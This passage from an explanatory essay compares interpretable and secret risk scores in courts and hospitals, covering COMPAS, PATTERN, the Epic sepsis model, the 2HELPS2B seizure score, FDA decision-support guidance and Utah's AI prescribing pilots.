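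Adding race barely improved predictions of the part of the score that remained after subtracting this curve. With boosted trees, the typical error fell from 0.520 without race to 0.506 with it.

ProPublica's published table sorts age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), so "straight line" does not describe its model exactly. The objection still holds because the score also changes with age within each band. But Rudin, Wang and Coker were also fitting surrogates, and they lacked all 22 answers about work, education and drug use. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, but they call this a hypothesis. Reading the formula could have settled the question, and running COMPAS while changing one input at a time could have settled much of it.

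### Unequal error rates

ProPublica's other evidence compares COMPAS scores with what people later did, so it needs no surrogate model and holds however COMPAS computes the scores. As *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been misclassified as higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were misclassified as low risk almost twice as often as Black defendants who reoffended.

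Northpointe replied with a different definition of fairness. The two sides could both be right about the numbers, as another invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, arrested again | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, arrested again | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Not arrested again but rated high risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

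A high rating corresponds to a 60% chance of arrest in both groups. But among people who are not arrested, those in group A are three times as likely to have a high rating, because a larger share of group A is arrested overall.

Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that ProPublica's flawed regression undermines this comparison too, since ProPublica evidently thought it necessary to adjust for age and criminal history. They also show that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, which is good evidence that the gap can arise without any use of race. The gap still remains, and a defendant wrongly rated high risk may not care which input was responsible. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) calls ProPublica's findings simply "not validated", which conflates the dispute about what COMPAS computes with the dispute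 about whether it is fair. A readable formula would have ended the first dispute, but the one about fairness would have continued, with better information about which inputs drive the difference.

### Two scores with public formulas

The Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed for pretrial release decisions, uses nine facts about age, charges and court record. The foundation has published the points for each. For the risk of missing a court date, a defendant gets 1 point for another pending charge, 1 for any past conviction, 2 for one missed court date in the past two years or 4 for more than one, and 1 for an older missed date. A defendant with a pending charge, no convictions and one recent missed date has 3 points, which a lawyer can check against the court's records in minutes.

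PATTERN, the risk score for federal prisoners, is longer and has a better-documented history of errors. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, which lets prisoners earn time credits towards early release. Only prisoners rated minimum or low risk, rather than medium or high, can earn the credits. PATTERN has separate versions for men and women and for any offense and violent offenses, each with up to 15 items. Under the points in force in early 2021, a 35-year-old man with a moderate criminal history score, a high school diploma, two completed programs, no drug problem and nothing else against him scored 21 + 16 − 4 − 4 − 9 = 20 for any offense, which is low risk. A 25-year-old man with the same record scored 34, which is medium risk.

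The Justice Department published the first version of the model in July 2019 and asked for comments. In response, it removed two inputs that people thought would worsen racial disparities: age at first arrest, and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily.

Other faults came to light in late 2020, when two criminologists reviewed the tool under contract. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that they worked from the development data and code, which the public did not have. They found two groups of errors:

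- **Misprints.** Official reports gave wrong points for three items and a wrong boundary between minimum and low risk, and prison staff had been using them. Women's criminal history, for instance, counted for up to 20 points towards the violence score when it should have counted for up to 10.
- **Faulty training data.** The developers had used people's age at release where the tool uses age at assessment. They had counted joining a program as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate program.

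The misprints had been public since January 2020, but a reader would have had trouble noticing them. Twenty points for a long criminal record is as plausible as ten, just as 1.2 was a plausible weight for low blood pressure in the hospital example. The errors in the training data affected the published table only through the points. When the reviewers corrected the data and retrained the model, 37 of its 60 weights changed.

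The corrections moved 14,170 prisoners into a different risk category. WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win* (2022) reported this as about 14,000 people in the wrong categories, but most of the moves did not affect eligibility to earn credits. The review's tables show that 5,478 people crossed the line between low and medium risk. Of these, 2,893 had been ineligible but should have been eligible under the corrected model, and 2,585 had been eligible but should not have been.

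The prison bureau fixed the misprints first and reassessed the 1,745 people they had affected. The retrained version took much longer. Connecticut Public (2022) reported in April that the department would introduce a new version in early May.

Meanwhile the bureau had found errors in the forms, which staff filled in by hand. When its researchers recalculated the scores by computer, more than 20% of prisoners had a different risk level from the one on file, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). With 15 independent entries, an error rate of 1% per entry would put a mistake on only 14% of forms, and not all of those mistakes would change the level. To reach 20%, staff must have got at least 1.5% of entries wrong on average, and probably many more. The errors were most common in complicated items such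 as counts of incident reports. Staff had recorded only the final level, so researchers had to retrieve paper files to find the cause. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

Publishing PATTERN helped outsiders object to its inputs, but reviewers found the numerical errors because the law requires a yearly review and they had the data and code. The published formula then made those errors easy to correct. It also let anyone check a hand-filled form against it, whereas a prisoner with a COMPAS score has no published formula to check against.

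### Clear formulas and biased records

Even a readable score that has no misprints and is filled in correctly can reproduce patterns in policing, because these models learn from arrests rather than crimes. Suppose people in two neighborhoods commit offenses equally often, but police make an arrest for half of the offenses in one and a quarter in the other. Someone who commits eight offenses will have about four arrests in the first neighborhood and two in the second. If the third CORELS rule counts arrests as prior offenses, it will flag only the person in the first neighborhood. The rule will still do well in tests on held-out records, because that person is also more likely to be arrested again.

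Using convictions instead of arrests as inputs, as the Public Safety Assessment does, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the model still predicts arrests.

Publishing how a program works can at least help people demonstrate the problem. In 2016 the company PredPol published a general description of its program for predicting where crimes will occur. Independent researchers rebuilt the program and ran it on police records. According to Washington Monthly, they showed that even if crime were spread evenly across a city, the program would send police to the areas that already dominated the records. New arrests there would seem to confirm its predictions. The fault lay in the police records, and examining the formula alone would not have revealed it.

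Reviews of PATTERN have found similar racial differences, and revising the tool has not removed them. The December 2021 review found that it overestimated the risk of any new offense for some groups, including Black women by 6 to 7% relative to white women, and underestimated the risk of violence for Black men and women. The Justice Department said the 2022 version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the issue. An August 2024 review by the National Institute of Justice still found overestimates for Black, Hispanic and Asian people. An American Civil Liberties Union official told NPR that no technical fix could make such tools fair. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies them, thought PATTERN might be worth saving because the alternative is the gut instinct of people with their own biases.

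Officials also depart from scores, which limits both the harm of a bug and the benefit of fixing it. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, examined 168 New York parole interviews that ended in denial. Most of the people had low COMPAS scores, and in 90% of the cases the board cited the original crime. The sample contains only denials, so it can't show how often the board follows the scores overall. The board also released Rodríguez despite a high score. Officials have less room to depart from PATTERN scores. *The First Step Act*, a legal article, points out that most states treat algorithms as guidelines, whereas Congress tied eligibility for early release to the score.

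### What courts have required

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high risk, and he received six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge the formula's accuracy because it was secret, and that it wrongly took account of his sex.

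The court allowed the score as long as it did not decide the sentence, and required that judges receive a written warning about its limits, including the secrecy. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers listed in his report. Such checking may achieve little. Rodríguez found a wrong answer and still had to search for other prisoners' forms to learn whether it mattered. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

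Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin argue for a stricter standard in *The Right to a Glass Box*. They use "glass box" to mean a model that people can fully understand. Judges have tolerated secret models partly because they assume such models are more accurate. Garrett and Rudin reply that glass boxes can be at least as accurate, and that criminal records contain so many errors that lawyers and judges need to be able to spot them. They conclude that the government should have to justify any use of a black box against a defendant.

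Three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which supports replacing it with an interpretable model. That argument is harder to extend to face recognition or the software that interprets mixed DNA samples, because a few rules could not replace those models. A court can still order a company to show its code to the defense under a confidentiality order. The developer of the DNA program STRmix offers this by policy, while the developer of its rival TrueAllele has resisted. Such disclosure has exposed at least one fault. In 2016 a federal judge made New York City hand over the code of its own DNA program, and defense experts then found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

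Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would regulate such software more generally. Rule 702 requires a human expert's methods to be reliable, but a party may be able to avoid that requirement by presenting a computer's output without an expert. The first draft of Rule 707, published in August 2025, applied the same requirement to "machine-generated evidence". Many commenters found that phrase too broad. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the draft in May to cover artificial intelligence, and added that the party offering the evidence must normally provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.

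An explanatory note to the new draft says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find its method unproven. A party can still get the result admitted by providing an expert's account of the training and validation studies that show a low error rate.

The committee did not send the draft out for comment again. It planned to consult technical experts first, at a meeting scheduled for October 15, 2026, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule would apply to trials in federal court, but the Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not govern bail or sentencing hearings, where judges consult risk scores, and they do not bind state parole boards like the one that denied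 Rodríguez parole.

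## Medicine

Hospitals, like courts, use both published and secret scores. For example, doctors can memorize one seizure score, but the owner of one sepsis model does not publish its formula.

### A seizure score that doctors can memorize

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. Monitoring a patient for a day or more is expensive and uses equipment that another patient may need. According to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Medicare claims for long-term video EEG more than doubled in five years.

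In 2017 Aaron Struck, Rudin and colleagues published a scoring system called 2HELPS2B, which estimates a patient's risk of seizures from a short first recording. Its name is a reminder of its six items:

| Item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| L | Certain repeating patterns that arise on one side of the brain, or on each side independently | 1 |
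| P | "Plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S | A past seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

The log-odds of a seizure are roughly the total minus 3. A total of 0 therefore means a risk of about 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50% and 4 means 73%.

A patient with a past seizure and isolated discharges has 2 points. If the person reading the recording also reports brief rhythmic bursts, the total rises to 4 and the risk increases from 27% to 73%. A neurologist who doubts the 73% can go back to the recording and check for that one pattern. The score therefore makes a misreading easy to trace, but only once someone doubts the result.

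The developers used more than 5,000 recordings and reported a C statistic of about 0.82. Doctors had already chosen the original patients for continuous monitoring, so the same total may mean a different risk in other patients. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that other researchers have since validated the score in critically ill patients and people with acute brain injuries, and applies it to patients who had only a brief routine EEG.

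In a 2020 validation study, Struck and colleagues used the score to decide how long to monitor patients. About an hour was enough for patients who scored 0 and 12 hours for those who scored 1, while those who scored 2 or more needed at least 24 hours. The developers also reported that two hospitals that adopted the score cut monitoring time per patient by more than 60%, which let them monitor more people.

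This is unusually good evidence that an interpretable model changed practice, but it doesn't show that patients did better. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial in which 364 patients had either at least 30 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures, but mortality after six months was similar. The score's clearest benefit may therefore be the time it saves. A black-box model with the same accuracy could have saved as much time, though doctors would have needed software to use it.

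### Comparing the edges of breast lesions

A scoring system needs someone to read the EEG first. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and Tao (2021) tried to make how a model reads an image interpretable too. Their model examines lumps in mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Radiologists pay close attention to a lump's edge, or margin, because a smooth margin suggests the lump is harmless and radiating spikes suggest cancer.

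Like the bird classifier, IAIA-BL compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It uses the similarities to score each type of margin, then uses those scores to estimate whether the lump is malignant. Radiologists had labeled the relevant pixels in some of the training images, and the training algorithm penalized comparisons that relied on other areas. This directly addresses the problem of hospital markers, because a marker in the corner of a mammogram is outside the labeled area.

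Barnett and colleagues report that IAIA-BL classified margins as accurately as a black-box network trained on the same data. They also found that it highlighted the relevant parts of the image, whereas other methods highlighted healthy tissue and "confounding information". But the accuracy result covers only margins, and a doctor deciding on a biopsy needs to know whether the lump may be malignant. A lump with a smooth margin can still be malignant, and a model that relies on margins alone will miss such a cancer even if it classifies the margin correctly.

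A shorter paper on the model, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), proposes that radiologists use the plausibility of each explanation to help decide whether to trust the prediction. This proposal assumes that explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong. Experiments with clinicians have tested a similar assumption about heat maps, and the results were discouraging.

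### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, the condition in the edited children's model, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's C statistic was only 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

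At the threshold the researchers studied, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospital stays. It flagged 843 of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late.

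Later tests elsewhere gave similar results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of 0 minutes.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) describes the first version of the model as a penalized logistic regression. This is a weighted sum that could have been published, so the model was a black box only because it was kept secret. The paper gives three possible reasons for the model's poor results: it used antibiotics as an input, it was trained on labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and it did not transfer well between hospitals.

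An invented example shows why antibiotics are a bad input for a model that predicts sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis, and doctors suspect it early in 60 of them and start antibiotics. They also give antibiotics to 90 of the other 900. A model that predicts sepsis whenever a patient is on antibiotics catches 60% of the cases and has a C statistic of 0.75. But it misses the 40 patients whose sepsis doctors didn't suspect early, because none of them is on antibiotics.

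If Epic had published its sepsis model's formula, a doctor would probably have questioned the use of antibiotics as an input. The formula would not have revealed the problem with the labels. One of the Michigan researchers told the University of Michigan IHPI, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Nobody could have worked out from the weights that the model would miss 67% of cases in Michigan. Outside testing exposed and measured the failure, and knowledge of the inputs and labels helped explain it afterwards.

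### A less readable model that performs better

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to read than a weighted sum, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, setting each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
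| Form | Weighted sum | Boosted trees |
| C statistic | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, but Epic had also changed how it built the model and let hospitals adjust it, so boosted trees may not be the reason. An additive model with the same corrections might have improved as much, but nobody has published that comparison.

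The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more than 40% of cases if it had used Emory's threshold. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model was reliable, and the researchers excluded them. If those cases are counted as misses, the share caught falls from 60% to about 42%.

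The result also depends heavily on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a C statistic for version 2 of 0.86 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The patient-level figure measures how well the model distinguishes patients who will develop sepsis at some point in their stay, while the prediction-level figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when reading a single score.

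Testing a model already in use can also make its alerts look more accurate than they are, because doctors act on them. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after hospitals switched versions, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

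By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the faulty first version, even though its test results had been published. Glenn Rodríguez likewise got no new score after the mistake on his form was admitted.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Doctors might protect patients from a faulty model if they could see what it was doing. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some cases they also saw a model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers assigned 226 participants to see explanations with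 these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that participants were right about 73% of the time without a model. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not significantly reduce this drop.

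The experiment is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, since it used a large group of clinicians, real cases and known faults. It is much weaker evidence about interpretable models. A doctor has to infer from a heat map over the bones that the model is using age, whereas a line reading "age 80 or over: add 3 points for pneumonia" would make that inference unnecessary. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a line. It might not have helped, since people in the apartment-pricing experiments who saw a formula sometimes followed its worst predictions more closely.

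*Fool Me Once?* (2024) provides a useful way to think about this. It sorts explanations of chest X-ray predictions by whether the advice is right and whether the explanation is good:

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor explanation** | Revealing | Confusing |
| **Good explanation** | Misleading | Convincing |

Explanations help a doctor catch a model's errors only if wrong predictions tend to have worse explanations than correct ones. Suppose 20 of 100 predictions are wrong, and a doctor rejects the 30 that have poor explanations. If wrong predictions tend to have worse explanations, those 30 might include 14 errors and 16 correct predictions. If the quality of an explanation is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, they will include only about 6 errors and 24 correct predictions.

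More recent evidence also gives little support for using explanations in clinical practice. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), an earlier experiment with 28 clinicians, found that more detailed explanations did not always improve trust or diagnoses of breast cancer.

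An alternative is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians treated hypothetical patients with respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and hiding those predictions restored most of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then missed more conditions that needed treatment, perhaps because they took the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This happened only among clinicians who were new to AI. A hospital would also need a way to identify which predictions to hide. This is difficult when a model has learned a shortcut, because it can make wrong predictions with high confidence, as the X-ray marker model would at the second hospital.

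### Three responses to unreliable explanations

Experiments like these support an earlier argument by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argued that post-hoc explanations can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which features in that part mattered. If it highlights the lung, a doctor who expects pneumonia will assume that the model detected pneumonia. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, but accepted that explanations can help developers troubleshoot a model.

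The evidence supports this division of labor. Heat maps helped researchers find the shortcuts in chest X-ray models because the researchers could look at many images and then run further tests, while a doctor with one patient can do neither. But this argument is mainly about explanations of black boxes. It counts against interpretable models only to the extent that doctors misread those too, and the experiments with laypeople and data scientists suggest that this is a real danger.

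In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should not require post-hoc explanations, which they distinguished from interpretable models. They said such explanations give only a false sense of understanding. They also considered them a poor basis for holding anyone accountable, because two nearly identical patients may get the same prediction with very different explanations. Babic and colleagues recommended that regulators concentrate instead on whether a system is safe and effective, using clinical trials where necessary.

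Rudin agrees with both papers about post-hoc explanations, but she argues that if explanations of black boxes are unreliable, hospitals should use models that don't need them. The seizure score shows that this can work for a few well-defined findings. The counterargument is that the models available for X-rays and free text are only partly interpretable, and a hospital that refused every black box would lose whatever extra accuracy it offered. The size of that loss varies by task, so neither side can settle the matter in general.

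In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London challenged the demand that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they give lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these treatments work justifies their use. Theories about mechanisms are often wrong, so London thought preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could harm patients.

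In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they knew were a sign of danger. The reasoning was easy to follow, but a randomized trial found that the drugs increased deaths. A readable model can be wrong in the same way, because a weight can seem plausible and still be incorrect.

One reply is that a model, unlike a drug, depends on how each hospital measures and records its patients. The Epic thresholds of 14 and 37 show how much this can matter. London's standard would require repeated local tests, which many hospitals don't carry out. The standard is also stricter than it sounds, because few prediction models have the kind of trial evidence that drugs must have.

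Another reply is that a successful trial can hide harm to a small group. Suppose researchers randomly assign 20,000 pneumonia patients to ordinary care or to care guided by a model that wrongly treats asthma as protective:

| | Ordinary care | Model-guided care |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 300 patients with asthma | 15 | 30 |
| Deaths among 9,700 other patients | 485 | 400 |
| Total deaths | 500 | 430 |

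The trial shows a clear overall benefit, even though the model has doubled the death rate among people with asthma. Researchers could find this harm by comparing the 300 patients with asthma in each group. But if they made the same kind of comparison for each of 46 patient characteristics, they would expect about one difference this convincing by chance alone. Someone who had read the model's asthma term would know in advance to compare the patients with asthma.

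Both methods are therefore useful, since without the trial nobody would know that the model saves 70 lives, and people would have no particular reason to look at asthma if they couldn't see the term. This resolves London's objection only where a readable model is nearly as accurate as the best alternative. If the best readable model saved only 20 lives, insisting on it would mean 50 more deaths, unless people used what they learned from reading it to repair the more accurate one.

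Doctors also could not choose a version of lithium with a known mechanism, whereas a developer can often build an interpretable model and compare it with the black box before anyone uses either.

### What the FDA lets doctors review for themselves

American law gives some weight to a doctor's ability to check a recommendation. Since 2016, certain decision-support software has not counted as a medical device, so it does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out how the agency reads the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

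1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as those in a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

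The FDA's guidance on the fourth criterion calls mainly for documentation, although the criterion sounds like a requirement for interpretable models. Developers should describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies. This applies "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". A black-box model can therefore qualify if its documentation is good enough, but according to the guidance, seeing how the logic applied to a particular patient will help.

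It also recommends telling the user about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, such as a blood pressure stored as 0. It advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the user.

A model can be interpretable and still not qualify for the exemption. However clearly IAIA-BL shows its comparisons, it fails the first criterion because it analyzes mammograms. A 2HELPS2B calculator might meet that criterion if a neurologist reads the EEG and enters the findings, but software that reads the EEG itself would not.

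The FDA also says software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical. A sepsis alert seems likely to qualify, but a seizure score used to plan the next day's monitoring is harder to classify.

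This rule makes sense given the experiments, since a formula is no safeguard if the doctor has no time to read it. According to the guidance, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, gets worse under pressure. But participants in Jabbour's experiment followed biased predictions in a survey, with no patient waiting, so having enough time to review a recommendation doesn't ensure that a doctor will notice what is wrong with it.

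The rules may soon change for newer systems. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency planned to draft advice on these devices over the following year and to finalize its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices.

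### Prescriptions without a doctor's review

Utah is trying a different safeguard that limits what an AI can do and does not depend on anyone following its reasoning. In October 2026, the state approved a Nolla Health system that issues initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physician review has three stages.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which adults submit facial images and answer structured questions, and an AI system chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. The system offers only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it does not cover severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards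 each day. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

The short list limits the harm from a bad choice of treatment, since the system can't prescribe a dangerous pill. It protects less against a wrong diagnosis, because someone whose rash isn't acne may use a harmless cream for weeks while the real condition goes untreated.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The remaining disagreements are not necessarily errors, because two dermatologists may also choose different creams. The first stage can catch common problems but is too small to rule out rare ones. If a physician found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

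A physician who checks weekly samples may also be slow to find a bug that appears later. Suppose the system treats 400 people a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and a software update causes wrong prescriptions for 1% of patients. The sample will include an affected patient about once every five weeks, by which time about 20 people will have received a wrong prescription. The physician must also recognize that one case as part of a pattern.

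Critics raised similar concerns about an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about it, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objected that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous.

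It is also unclear how the acne pilot fits with federal law. Gerke, who wrote the 2021 paper with Babic, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. It appears to be a device under the January guidance, which treats any image analyzed for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it wasn't taken for that purpose, and counts software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. That does not settle whether the FDA would require a review before the system goes on sale.
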